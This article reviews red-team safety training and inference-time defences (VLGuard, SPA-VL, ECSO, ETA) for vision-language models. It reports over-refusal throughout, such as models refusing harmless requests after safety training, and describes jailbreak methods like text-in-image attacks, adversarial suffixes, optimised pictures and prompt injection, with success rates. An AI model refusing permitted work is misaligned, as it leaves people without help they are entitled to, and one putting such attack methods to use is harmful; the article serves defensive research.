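# Red-team safety training for multimodal AI models: what it costs and what it fails to cover

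## Red-team safety training and the objection to it

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes images, audio or video as well as text. Most safety research on these models concerns vision-language models, which read images and text and answer in text. Developers train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or malware, but users can often get around the refusal by including an image. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave to find such failures before others do. The practice began in US military simulations of the 1960s, and *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces its spread to cybersecurity, airport security and AI.

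In red-team safety training, developers collect the attacks that worked in red-teaming, pair each with a safe answer, and fine-tune the model on the pairs, which means continuing its training on a comparatively small dataset. Critics object that this takes too much human labour and that no collection of attacks can be complete. They conclude that protection should act while the model is answering.

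### The parts of a vision-language model

A typical vision-language model has an image encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder turns a picture into a series of vectors. The language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector too, called an embedding. The connector, usually a small network, maps the image vectors into the same high-dimensional space as the token embeddings, so that the language model can process them alongside the user's question. The language model then writes its answer one token at a time, and at each step it computes P(next token | image embeddings, text embeddings, answer so far).

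Much of the argument about images and safety depends on a difference between text and image embeddings. Text embeddings come from a fixed vocabulary, so there are finitely many of them, while image embeddings can fall anywhere in a continuous range.

Developers usually build a multimodal model from a language model that already has safety training. They attach an encoder, train the connector, and then fine-tune the language model on tasks such as captioning pictures and answering questions about them. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Rong and colleagues, 2025) points out that the encoder commonly stays frozen during this last stage, so it gets no safety training of its own.

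### From a list of harms to a safer model

Red-team safety training starts with a list of harms. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) takes its list from the usage rules that OpenAI and Meta publish. The red team then looks for inputs that elicit each harm. For a vision-language model, it has to consider both harmful pictures and innocent pictures with harmful instructions about them. People can write these inputs by hand, gather them from existing datasets or have another model generate them. Attacks that work the same way, such as harmful requests carried by an image, form an attack class.

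Each successful attack then needs a safe answer, usually a refusal with a reason. Some datasets instead contain two answers to the same request, with the better one labelled, and training pushes the model towards it. Developers also include harmless requests with helpful answers, because without them the model starts to refuse harmless requests, a problem called over-refusal. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that will not explain how to "kill" a computer process.

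After fine-tuning, developers test the model, usually by measuring its attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce a harmful answer. A good test includes attacks that the developers kept out of training, and harmless requests to catch over-refusal. The success rate depends heavily on how the testers decide that an attack has worked. Some count every answer that lacks a stock refusal phrase as a success, while others have a language model judge the answer. In *ETA*, Ding, Li and Zhang (2024) scored the open model LLaVA-1.5-7B both ways on one set of harmful requests, and got an unsafe rate of 46% with the judge model and 72% with phrase matching. Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

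Red-team safety training can fail to make a model safer. In *MLLM-Protector*, Pi, Han and colleagues (2024) started from a text dataset in which every malicious query already had two answers, labelled for harm. They made pictures to go with each query, kept the harmless answers as training targets, and fine-tuned LLaVA-7B on the resulting set of about 60,000 image-text pairs. They describe the safety gain on a benchmark of image-based attacks as marginal, but in their own averages attack success rose from 61.1% to 63.6% on pictures of written keywords, and from 61.1% to 65.8% on pictures that combined keywords with an illustration. The model also lost much of its general ability. This is one recipe on one early model, and Zong and colleagues report large gains from about a twentieth as many pairs, so dataset size evidently does not determine whether the training works.

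The training described so far uses a fixed set of attacks. Researchers sometimes call that adversarial training, but in the strict sense the term means training against an attacker that keeps generating new attacks on the current model as it learns. A recent example is GPT-Red, an attacking model that OpenAI built to harden its other models. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) describes a loop in which the attacker and several defending models improve against each other over many rounds. The attacker earns a reward for causing a valid failure, and the defenders earn theirs for resisting and still finishing their original task, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). If the defenders didn't have to finish the task, they could win by refusing everything. Most of the effort went into prompt injection, where an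 attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as a web page. GPT-Red is therefore much better evidence about automated red-teaming in general than about attacks through images.

### Why images weaken existing safety training

Three findings from 2024 suggest why a vision-language model built on a safety-trained language model inherits only part of its protection.

Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, gave five open models 1,110 harmful requests, once with a picture and once without. Only the text of each request is harmful, and a model can answer it without looking at the picture, so any difference between the two runs comes from the presence of the picture. Most of the models gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time with the picture (Qwen-VL-Chat was the exception), while all five came close to 100% without it.

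What the picture contains matters too. The same researchers ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on a second benchmark, in which the text is mostly innocent and the picture carries the harm. The model gave harmless answers to 82% of the text-only versions and to 85% of the versions with a generated illustration. When the picture contained the harmful keywords in writing, the rate fell to about 48%. (That is the mean of the paper's eight category scores. Its printed average, 31.7%, does not match them.)

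Zong and colleagues tested whether visual fine-tuning makes a language model less safe even when there is no picture, by giving identical text prompts to a model before and after the fine-tuning. On a set of 200 unsafe prompts, the original 7-billion-parameter model failed to refuse 9.5%, and LLaVA-1.5-7B, which builds on it, failed to refuse 26.5%. Harmful training data was part of the cause. An automatic classifier flagged 247 harmful samples, but retraining without them lowered the figure only to 22.5%. Zong and colleagues conclude that visual fine-tuning makes a language model forget its safety training even when the data are clean, though they grant that the classifier probably missed some harmful samples. Their larger model recovered better. After the same cleaning, the 13-billion-parameter version failed to refuse 6.5% of the unsafe prompts, compared with 5.5% for its original, but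 a simple text attack still succeeded against it 63% of the time, up from 50%.

This forgetting is compatible with the near-perfect safety record that Gou and colleagues found once they removed the pictures, because it is slight for plainly harmful requests. On a standard list of such requests, Zong and colleagues saw LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate rise only from 3.3% to 6.5%. For these requests, adding a picture appears to weaken safety far more than fine-tuning does.

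Ding and colleagues suggest that a harmful picture may never trigger the refusal that equivalent words would, because the language model learned to refuse on text embeddings, and image embeddings lie away from all of these. To test this, they replaced each image embedding with the nearest text embedding before it reached the language model. The unsafe rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 46.0% to 39.3%, a drop of about 7 percentage points that the paper reports as a 7% reduction. The rate fell further for other models, such as the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, where it went from 40.8% to 24.9%.

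The paper calls this direct evidence for its hypothesis. The result supports the hypothesis, but the replacement also removes visual detail, and a model that sees less of a harmful picture may answer less harmfully for that reason alone. Most of the 7-billion-parameter model's unsafe answers on this test also remained after the change.

These experiments all used older open models, most of them small, but the weakness persists. *MMAligner* (2026) describes models that refuse an unsafe request in text but answer it when it comes with an image. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models had a misalignment score of about 39 on tests with images and about 1 on tests with text alone, so text-only testing would have missed nearly all of the misalignment.

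*Risk Awareness Injection* (2026), which begins with a study of Qwen2-VL, offers a more specific explanation and attributes the failure to how the two modalities are joined. On this account, the language model can still detect unsafe content, but the warning signs in a picture are not encoded in a form it can detect, and they weaken further from layer to layer. This is more consistent with the result of Gou and colleagues than with the model having forgotten its safety training entirely. On any of these accounts, safety training on text does not automatically carry over to pictures, a pattern that *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) also finds across earlier studies. A developer who wants to protect the model by training therefore needs attacks that include pictures.

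### The objection

Gou and colleagues object that "red-teaming is labor-intensive and may not encompass all potential attack vectors". They say this in their related-work section, just after mentioning three red-team datasets, and give no measurements there of the hours red-teaming takes or the attacks it misses.

Pi and colleagues had made a similar argument two months earlier. They said that images vary continuously and so present a far larger space of inputs than text, which makes it hard to assemble training images for every scenario. Ding and colleagues later repeated both complaints and added that safety learned from red-team data generalises weakly to other domains and attacks. One of the three papers they cite for this, by Gou and colleagues, makes the same claim without measuring it.

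The objection combines a claim about cost, a claim about coverage and an inference from the two, and each needs its own evidence.

Few openly dispute that red-teaming by hand takes a lot of work. *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (2024) describes it as resource-intensive and dependent on skilled people. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) calls current approaches "not scalable, creating a bottleneck", though OpenAI was presenting an automated replacement and had a reason to stress the point. It remains unclear how much of the work has to be done by hand. Zong and colleagues had GPT-4 write the instructions and answers for their dataset. Gou and colleagues themselves used their defence to produce safe answers for fine-tuning, without extra human work.

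The coverage claim is worth debating if coverage means the share of possible attacks that the training protects against, weighted by how likely people are to use them, so that rarely used attacks count for little. The claim is trivially true if it means only that a finite dataset cannot contain every possible picture. A model that has learned to refuse one attack may also refuse similar ones that are not in the dataset. Counting training examples cannot show whether it does, but testing the model on attacks held out of training can.

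The objection is weakest where it concludes that inference-time defences are the better choice. These defences act while the model is answering and leave its weights unchanged. Even if red-teaming is expensive and incomplete, the conclusion follows only if inference-time defences don't have the same faults, and Gou and colleagues give no argument that they don't. Later in the same paragraph, they criticise one such defence, handwritten safety instructions, because it may become less effective "when new attacks emerge", which is the same coverage problem they raise against red-teaming. The hardest test for any defence is an adaptive attacker, someone who knows how it works and designs attacks against it.

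Researchers have responded to this difficulty in three ways. Zong and colleagues argue that a small, carefully chosen dataset is enough, and that fine-tuning on it makes a model much safer while barely reducing its usefulness. Gou and colleagues, Pi and colleagues, and Ding and colleagues prefer to defend the model at inference time, by checking its answers and replacing or regenerating the unsafe ones. OpenAI continues red-teaming but automates it, expecting that stronger models will be stronger attackers and will keep finding attacks that human testers would miss.

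## The case that a small curated dataset is enough

Zong and colleagues found that visual fine-tuning makes a language model forget part of its safety training. If so, brief training on examples with pictures might restore it, and developers would not need to collect every possible attack. To test this, Zong and colleagues built a dataset called VLGuard. They report that fine-tuning on it takes under an hour and protects against a category of harm they had left out of the training data. If those results hold generally, they answer the complaints about both cost and coverage, because the training is inexpensive and the data don't have to be complete.

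### How VLGuard was built

Zong and colleagues took their pictures from five existing collections. The training set has 2,000 of these pictures: 900 Flickr photographs from a privacy dataset, 500 hateful memes, 100 harmful political memes, 300 pictures of objects such as weapons and cigarettes, and 200 clickbait or deceptive advertisements. The harms fall into four categories (privacy, risky behaviour, deception and hateful speech) and nine subcategories, such as violence and disinformation.

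GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that reads images, wrote the instructions and responses for each example. Following a single prompt, it first decided whether the picture was harmful. If it was, GPT-4V chose a category, wrote an instruction about the picture, and then wrote a refusal with an explanation of 100 to 200 words. If the picture was harmless, it wrote two instructions, one that it could answer and one that OpenAI's usage policy forbade, with a suitable response to each. For example, the dataset pairs a photograph of a woman watching a musician with a question about her facial expression, which gets an answer, and with a request for her personal details, which gets a refusal. Because the same picture appears with both, a model trained on them has to use the instruction to decide whether to refuse.

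The 2,000 pictures yield about 3,000 instruction-response pairs. (The main text of the paper counts 977 harmful and 1,023 safe training pictures, and the appendix has the numbers the other way round. The subcategory counts add up to 1,023 harmful ones, so the appendix is probably right.)

One of the researchers judged 100 pictures as safe or harmful without knowing GPT-4V's verdicts, and agreed with it on 81. Of the 50 that GPT-4V had passed as safe, the researcher considered 11 harmful. That is a lot of noise for a curated dataset, but the training still worked.

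Developers can use VLGuard in two ways. In post-hoc fine-tuning, they train a finished model further on VLGuard plus 5,000 ordinary examples from the model's original training data. In mixed fine-tuning, they add VLGuard to the original data and repeat the whole visual training stage, which requires the full original dataset and enough computing power to train on it again. VLGuard then makes up only 0.3% of the data for LLaVA-1.5. Both methods train the model on refusals in the same way as on other answers, using the ordinary objective of minimising −Σ log P(next token | image, instruction, answer so far) over the tokens of the target answer.

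### Results on LLaVA-1.5

Post-hoc fine-tuning of LLaVA-1.5-7B took less than an hour on two A100 GPUs. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, except for the last row, where higher is better. XSTest is a set of text prompts, some unsafe and others harmless but alarmingly worded.

| Test | Original language model | LLaVA-1.5-7B | After post-hoc training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep (harmful requests shown as images) | – | 90.4 | 0.0 |
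| Unsafe requests about safe images | – | 87.5 | 0.9 |
| Unsafe images | – | 72.6 | 0.2 |
| Harmful text requests | 3.3 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| The same requests with a simple jailbreak suffix | 69.4 | 78.3 | 13.1 |
| Unsafe XSTest prompts | 9.5 | 26.5 | 6.0 |
| Safe XSTest prompts answered | 74.0 | 91.2 | 80.8 |

The FigStep result is the most impressive of the three image results because the attack is unlike VLGuard's training data. FigStep turns a harmful request into a picture of written text, and none of VLGuard's five sources is made up of such pictures, although its memes do contain writing. The other two image tests use VLGuard's own test set, which has the same sources and the same automated author as the training set, so they are weaker evidence of protection against unfamiliar attacks.

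After safety training by Zong and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused more unsafe text prompts than the language model it was built from, and answered more of the safe ones. On these tests, the training did more than restore the safety that visual fine-tuning had removed.

All these figures come from phrase matching, which could overstate the safety of a model just trained on stock refusals. Zong and colleagues therefore scored the answers again with Llama Guard, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe, and the FigStep rate still fell from 88.8% to zero. Three people also compared answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. They preferred the new answers for 93% of unsafe requests about safe images, 97% of unsafe images, and 55% of harmless requests, the last being close to an even split. That comparison used only 30 samples of each kind.

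Usefulness barely changed on standard tests. When post-hoc training updated only a small set of added weights, the average score on two visual question-answering benchmarks rose from 61.4 to 62.8. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA gave similar safety results. MiniGPT-v2, which has a different connector, improved less. It still responded to 12.4% of unsafe images after post-hoc training, down from 87.3%.

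### How much data, and what kind

Zong and colleagues then varied the number of safety examples from 100 to 2,000 while keeping the harmless data constant. A small number was enough to make the model refuse plainly harmful requests. Resistance to the jailbreak suffix depended more on the number of examples, and improved as they added more. The number needed therefore depends on how well the attacker disguises the request.

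The researchers grant that no dataset can cover every type of harm, so they tested whether a model would learn to refuse a type it had not seen. They drew two sets of 500 pictures from VLGuard, one at random and one with every privacy example removed, and trained a model on each. The model trained without privacy examples still refused every harmful privacy picture in the test set.

This is evidence that refusal spreads from one topic to another. But the test is small, since VLGuard's appendix lists only 69 harmful privacy pictures in the test set. Those pictures also came from the same collections as the training pictures, and GPT-4V wrote the instructions for both. The experiment changed the topic of the request but not the type of attack. A model that refused everything would also have passed, so the result is only as reliable as the checks on over-refusal.

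Over-refusal was the main difficulty. When Zong and colleagues trained on VLGuard alone, the share of safe XSTest prompts that the model answered fell from 91.2% to 41.6%, even though about a third of VLGuard consists of harmless pairs. Adding 5,000 examples from LLaVA's original training data raised the share to 80.8%, still about 10 percentage points below the original model's, and 5,000 text-only examples from another dataset worked just as well. In practice, the small dataset is therefore about 8,000 pairs, most of them harmless. The extra pairs cost almost nothing because developers already have them. The question-answering benchmarks didn't reveal the over-refusal, since their average was 61.6 after training on VLGuard alone and 61.4 for the original model.

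### RTVLM and SPA-VL

*Red Teaming Visual Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) presented RTVLM, a dataset of 5,200 samples that took more human work to build. People wrote some of the questions, GPT-4 generated others from human examples, and people checked the results. Fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5 on this data raised its score by 10% on RTVLM's own test set and by 13% on a separate hallucination benchmark, with no noticeable loss of general ability.

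RTVLM defines red-teaming broadly. It includes 1,800 samples that test whether misleading text or pictures cause factual mistakes, and 2,000 that test whether the model treats people of different races and genders fairly. Another 400 concern privacy, and 1,000 concern safety, including 400 jailbreaks that use images. GPT-4V gave most of the scores, which are out of ten, and the overall gain combines all these tasks. That gain supports the view that a few thousand examples can change a model's behaviour, but it doesn't show how many harmful requests the training stops.

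*SPA-VL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a much larger dataset, with 100,788 samples in 53 subcategories of harm. Each sample has a picture, a question, a preferred answer and a rejected one. The researchers automated every stage. They searched a public image collection with six keywords for each subcategory, and Google's Gemini wrote an easy question about each picture, then turned it into a harder question and a harder statement. Twelve models supplied the answers. An automatic judge sorted these by safety, and GPT-4V picked the better of two, then compared them again in reversed order to remove any bias towards the answer it read first.

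Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on these preferences. One of their two methods, direct preference optimisation, makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, using the model before training as the baseline for both. The preferred answer doesn't have to be good for this to work. The automatic judge classified 11.7% of the preferred answers as unsafe, compared with 42.2% of the rejected ones. Training a model simply to copy the preferred answers would therefore teach it some unsafe ones.

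Zhang and colleagues report that their models were safer than other open models, including some with safety training, and that safety improved as they added data. This is consistent with the VLGuard results, since Zong and colleagues also found that more data helped against disguised requests. But Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that 2,000 pictures are some way short of the best curated data can achieve.

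### Small datasets on newer models

The models in these experiments are now old, and newer ones fail in different ways. In *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?*, Deng, Xing and colleagues (2026) report that existing models handle some explicit threats well, including those in FigStep and VLGuard. On implicit risks, where a picture and a request are harmless separately but dangerous together, the rate of unsafe responses ranges from 30% to over 64%. In one example, a user shows a photograph of wild mushrooms and asks how to cook them. A flat refusal would be safe but not much use, so the better response is to warn that nobody can tell from the picture whether the mushrooms are edible, and then explain how to cook ones that are.

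Deng and colleagues therefore count an answer as successful only if a judge model gives it the top safety grade and at least two out of three for helpfulness. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B on VLGuard, on 30,000 pairs from SPA-VL, and with their own method. They also tested SafeGRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and rewards them according to safety rules. The table shows the percentage of successful answers.

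| Test | Untrained | VLGuard | SPA-VL | SafeGRPO | Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIUO and HoliSafe (implicit risks) | 43.9 | 40.8 | 50.3 | 45.4 | 53.5 |
| BeaverTails-V (a range of harms) | 31.0 | 8.5 | 44.0 | 30.5 | 49.0 |
| MSSBench (risks that depend on the scene) | 39.0 | 32.5 | 35.5 | 38.8 | 39.0 |
| MOSSBench (harmless but alarming requests) | 29.3 | 8.0 | 36.3 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
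| MM-SafetyBench (image-based attacks) | 30.3 | 0.3 | 32.3 | 28.7 | 34.1 |

Training on VLGuard made the newer model worse on every test. A bare refusal fails the helpfulness requirement, so the 0.3% on MM-SafetyBench doesn't mean that the model answered harmful requests. The drop on MOSSBench, where the requests are harmless, points to severe over-refusal. In one published example, the model refused to suggest ways to use a balcony in a dramatic scene. It also lost general ability, and its overall score on two ordinary benchmarks fell from 53.3 to 39.8.

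*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result from the SafeGRPO paper, in which VLGuard training raised refusals of harmless MOSSBench requests from 21.0% to 95.0% on a larger Qwen3 model. If the researchers in either case left out VLGuard's 5,000 harmless examples, the original ablation would predict this over-refusal. If they included the examples, the recipe works less well on newer models than it did on older ones. A newer model already refuses most explicit requests, so more practice at refusing helps it less and is more likely to make it refuse harmless ones.

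The idea of a small dataset has lasted better than VLGuard itself. Deng and colleagues used only 1,447 safety examples, plus 2,500 ordinary dialogues to preserve general ability. For each safety example, an automated pipeline wrote a note that records what is visible in the picture, how it relates to the request, what remains uncertain, and which information could be dangerous. They then ran two copies of the same model. The student saw the picture and the request and wrote an answer. The teacher, whose weights stayed fixed, also saw the note. At each position in the student's answer, the training compared two probability distributions:

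- teacher: q = P(next token | image, request, note, answer so far)
- student: p = P(next token | image, request, answer so far)

The loss is KL(q ‖ p) averaged over positions, which measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's. Minimising it trains the student to answer as if it had been given the note, so the finished model doesn't need one.

The quality of the notes strongly affected the results. Before any training, Deng and colleagues gave the model notes from an earlier dataset, which often speculated about the user's motives. With these notes, the share of answers that opened with a refusal rose from 12.9% to 45.0%, and successful answers fell from 25.0% to 11.7%. With the new notes, successful answers rose to 41.7%. In the training experiment, attaching each note to the wrong example reduced the score on implicit risks from 53.5% to 43.6%, almost the same as the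 untrained model's score.

The new method also beat SPA-VL with about 95% fewer safety examples, but the two differ in training method as well as data, and Deng and colleagues say this is not a controlled test of dataset size. The gains are also moderate. Nearly half the answers on implicit risks still fail, and on a LLaVA model the score rose only from 40.9% to 44.1%.

Part of the gain on implicit risks may also have little to do with reading the picture. HoliSafe supplies some of the test cases. It labels the picture, the text and their combination separately (*Reading, Not Manipulating*, 2026), and in some cases only the combination is unsafe. But *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) reports that models could often tell these cases from entirely safe ones without the picture. Given only the text, the best of fourteen models ranked a random unsafe case above a random safe one about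 91% of the time. On a part of MSSBench where the instruction text is identical, every model stayed near chance even with the picture. MSSBench is also the only test on which Deng and colleagues' training did not improve Qwen3-VL-4B, although their LLaVA model gained 4 points.

The strongest recent result for a small dataset comes from Shayegani and colleagues. They studied models that can answer by marking a point or drawing a box on a picture, which a robot or a computer-use agent might then act on. All five models they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, refused far fewer harmful requests when asked to mark something than when asked to reply in words. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on 120 refusals, together with a few thousand harmless and ordinary pointing examples. The model then refused 96.5% of directly harmful pointing requests, up from 9.7%. It also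 refused 68.9% of robot-safety requests, up from 4.9%, although the training data didn't cover that domain. Its accuracy on ordinary pointing stayed the same, but it refused 24.7% of harmless MOSSBench requests, up from 15.3%.

So few examples were enough only because they had the right form. When the researchers removed all the safety examples that involved pointing, the remaining 20 refusals in words made the model safer when it answered in words, but it refused only 1.8% of directly harmful pointing requests, fewer than before training. The dataset also needed matching harmless examples. Without them, the model refused every harmless pointing request in a test of social bias. A small dataset can therefore fix a known weakness quickly, but developers have to know what kind of request to include.

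### The limits that Zong and colleagues concede

Zong and colleagues describe VLGuard as an initial layer of safety that offers some resilience against common attacks, and they expect more sophisticated attacks to get through. Some did in their own tests, which used an automated attacker that sees only the model's replies and repeatedly revises its prompts. The attacker succeeded 62% of the time against the original LLaVA-1.5-7B, 34% after post-hoc training, and 20% after mixed training. They limited how long it could search to keep the test affordable.

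Safety training gave less protection against an attacker with access to the model's weights. With an ordinary picture, the original model produced toxic text in 39.0% of cases and the post-hoc version in 15.2%. When the attacker optimised the picture against each model's weights, the rates rose to 49.1% and 37.9%. The post-hoc version was still safer than the original under attack, but it produced toxic text almost as often as the original did with an ordinary picture. Zong and colleagues leave defences against such attacks to future work, since users of a commercial model normally can't see its weights. However, anyone can download the weights of an open model like LLaVA.

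The VLGuard paper concedes that its training set was limited to 2,000 pictures because GPT-4V was expensive, and it leaves a larger set for later work. Its data-size experiment suggests that more examples would help most against disguised requests, where VLGuard is weakest.

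## The case for defending the model at inference time

A small dataset works best when developers already know which weakness to fix. Supporters of inference-time defence argue that developers can protect a model without knowing this. They say the language model inside a vision-language model can still refuse harmful requests, but pictures keep that ability from taking effect. They expect reactivating it while the model is answering to take less work than collecting attacks, because nobody has to write examples or retrain the model. They also expect it to work against more kinds of attack, because the model can detect a harmful answer however it was produced.

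Gou and colleagues base this argument on two experiments. The first compared the same harmful requests with and without a picture, and safe behaviour returned almost completely when the picture was removed. The second tested whether models can identify harmful answers. The researchers collected 1,000 answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, half of them safe and half unsafe according to GPT-4 and a manual check, and had five models classify them. LLaVA-1.5-7B and ShareGPT4V-7B were right more than 95% of the time, with or without the picture. LLaVA therefore usually classified its own harmful answers as harmful. Gou and colleagues suggest that judging an answer is easier than producing a safe one.

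### ECSO: answering again without the picture

Their defence, ECSO (short for "Eyes Closed, Safety On"), uses both findings. Let F be the model, v the picture and x the user's request, and let each P be a fixed prompt template. ECSO then has four steps:

1. The model answers as usual: ỹ = F(v, x).
2. The model judges its own answer: s = F(v, P_det(x, ỹ)). The prompt asks whether the answer is harmful, unsafe or unethical, and the model replies yes or no. If it replies no, the user receives ỹ and the process ends.
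3. If it replies yes, the model describes the picture with the request in mind: c = F(v, P_trans(x)).
4. The model answers again from the description alone: y = F(null, P_gen(c, x)), where null stands for the missing picture. The prompt tells it to be harmless and ethical.

If the picture contains a harmful phrase, the description will usually repeat it, so the phrase reaches the language model as text, the form in which it learned to refuse. The description has to take the request into account because a general caption may omit what the user asked about. In one of the paper's examples, the question depends on where two elephants are standing, and only the caption written for that question mentions their positions.

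Gou and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on MM-SafetyBench, where the harm is mostly in the picture. The table shows the percentage of harmless answers.

| Picture | Unprotected | With ECSO | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated illustration | 85.0 | 95.4 | 10.4 |
| Harmful keywords in writing | 48.1 | 90.3 | 42.2 |
| Illustration with keywords | 48.8 | 86.4 | 37.6 |

The figures for keyword pictures without the defense are again means of the category scores rather than the paper's printed averages. The paper's stated gains are consistent with these means.

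These averages cover eight of the benchmark's thirteen scenarios. Gou and colleagues moved the full results to an appendix because language models did badly on the other five scenarios even without pictures. This is reasonable for testing whether ECSO restores existing safety, but it means the headline gains concern harms that the language model could already handle fairly well. Gou and colleagues acknowledge that any gap in the language model's safety training will weaken ECSO too.

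ECSO also raised the model's harmless rate above the text-only level it was meant to restore. That level was about 82% on text-only versions of the questions, lower than all three ECSO scores. Gou and colleagues attribute the difference to the instruction to be harmless and ethical, so part of the gain comes from an ordinary safety prompt.

On VLSafe, the benchmark that pairs harmful text with benign pictures, ECSO raised LLaVA's harmless rate from about 20% to 91.8%. When the researchers kept the caption but put the picture back in the final step, the rate was still 85.6%. Removing the picture therefore accounts for only about 6 of the 71 points gained. Removing it mattered more on MM-SafetyBench, as one would expect when the harmful content is in the picture.

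The self-check rarely raised a false alarm on ordinary visual questions. Across three benchmarks, LLaVA wrongly flagged about 1% of its answers or fewer, and the highest rate for any of the five models was 4.6%, on one benchmark. A false alarm does limited damage because the user still gets an answer based on the caption. Gou and colleagues found almost no change in benchmark scores, although these benchmarks don't include harmless requests that sound alarming.

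Ding and colleagues later tested ECSO on harder attacks and found much smaller gains. When an attack combined FigStep's pictures of written requests with an adversarial text suffix, ECSO reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate only from 62% to 59%. One likely reason is that ECSO's final step removes the picture but keeps the user's text, so an attack in the text can still work.

### ETA: two outside checks and a guided rewrite

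ETA ("Evaluating Then Aligning"), the defence that Ding and colleagues propose, doesn't rely on the model to judge itself. It checks the picture with CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text as vectors in a shared space, so that a picture lies close to text that describes it. The picture's score is its cosine similarity to a prompt listing common unsafe categories:

S_pre = max(cos(CLIP(picture), CLIP(category prompt)), 0)

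ETA classifies the picture as unsafe if S_pre is at least 0.16. Ding and colleagues tested this score on 100 pictures from MM-SafetyBench and 100 from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and it separated the two groups clearly. The test was easy because MM-SafetyBench's pictures are generated illustrations or written keywords, so some of the separation may reflect style.

The second check uses a reward model, which is trained on preferences between answers so that it can score new ones. It scores the text of the answer, and ETA counts the answer as unsafe if this score, S_post, is 0.06 or lower. ETA intervenes only when both checks find a problem. Ding and colleagues tried several ways of combining the checks, and this one best balanced safety and usefulness.

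An illustrative calculation shows what the rule trades away. Suppose one check catches 90% of harmful cases and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, while the other catches 80% and wrongly flags 5%. If their errors are independent, the two possible rules give these results:

| Rule | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Both checks must flag | 0.90 × 0.80 = 72% | 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% |
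| Either check is enough | 1 − 0.10 × 0.20 = 98% | 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 14.5% |

If 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, requiring both flags before acting catches 72 of them and disrupts about 50 harmless requests. Acting on either flag catches 98 but disrupts about 1,436. With so few harmful requests, a developer who cares about ordinary users has a strong reason to require both flags, even though 26 more harmful requests get through.

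Real checks are unlikely to be independent. If they tend to catch the same harmful cases, requiring both to flag a case catches more than 72%, though never more than the 80% that the weaker check catches alone. ETA checks the image and the answer separately, so it can miss a harmful request that comes with an innocent picture, as in VLSafe. The image check should pass the picture, and ETA then leaves the answer unchanged however badly the reward model scores it.

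When both checks flag a problem, ETA discards the answer and starts a new one with a safe opening phrase such as "As an AI assistant,". The phrase influences the rest of the answer because each token depends on the ones before it. On its own, though, the phrase often led to an answer that began with a refusal, continued with "However" and then gave the harmful content.

ETA therefore also controls the rest of the answer. For each sentence, the model writes N = 5 candidates, and ETA keeps the one with the highest score:

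S = S_post(answer so far) + α · S_u(picture, candidate sentence)

S_u is the CLIP similarity between the picture and the sentence, so it favours answers relevant to the picture. For the first sentence, α is zero, so only the reward model counts. For the i-th sentence after that, α = 1/i. On the harmful part of SPA-VL's test set, the opening phrase alone reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate from 46.0% to 30.9%, and the sentence search alone reduced it to 32.1%. Together they reduced it to 17.0%.

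Ding and colleagues compared the two defences on several benchmarks. The table gives unsafe rates in per cent for the two sizes of LLaVA-1.5.

| Test | 7B unprotected | ECSO | ETA | 13B unprotected | ECSO | ETA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPA-VL | 46.0 | 23.4 | 17.0 | 40.8 | 15.5 | 15.1 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 40.5 | 15.9 | 15.8 | 41.0 | 13.8 | 11.7 |
| FigStep | 58.6 | 37.4 | 7.8 | 61.6 | 15.0 | 22.6 |
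| FigStep with a text suffix | 62.0 | 59.0 | 22.6 | 66.4 | 37.2 | 20.8 |
| Optimised picture with harmful text | 97.5 | 95.0 | 22.5 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 12.5 |

On MM-SafetyBench the two defences are almost equal, and ECSO does better on FigStep with the larger model. ETA is clearly better on the last two rows, where the attack includes an adversarial suffix or a picture the attacker optimised against a model.

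The paper's headline claim, an 87.5% reduction in the unsafe rate on cross-modality attacks, refers to the last row, where the rate fell from 100% to 12.5% on LLaVA-1.5-13B. The rate fell by 75 points on the 7-billion-parameter version, but only from 7.5% to 5% on InternLM-XComposer-2.5. All the rates in this test are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that it used only about 40 prompts.

Ding and colleagues also measured helpfulness by asking GPT-4 to compare answers on SPA-VL's helpfulness test. ETA's answers won or tied against the unprotected model's 96.6% of the time. This figure is high partly because ties count and ETA leaves most harmless answers unchanged. The comparison with models fine-tuned on VLGuard is more informative for the dispute over training. ETA won or tied 54.6% of the time against the post-hoc version and 56.7% against the mixed version. Since these figures also include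 ties, they show that ETA is roughly as helpful as the fine-tuned models but don't establish that it is better.

### Immune: steering each word

ECSO and ETA repair an answer after the model has generated it. *Immune* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence that acts on every token and gives a theoretical argument for why training alone is not enough.

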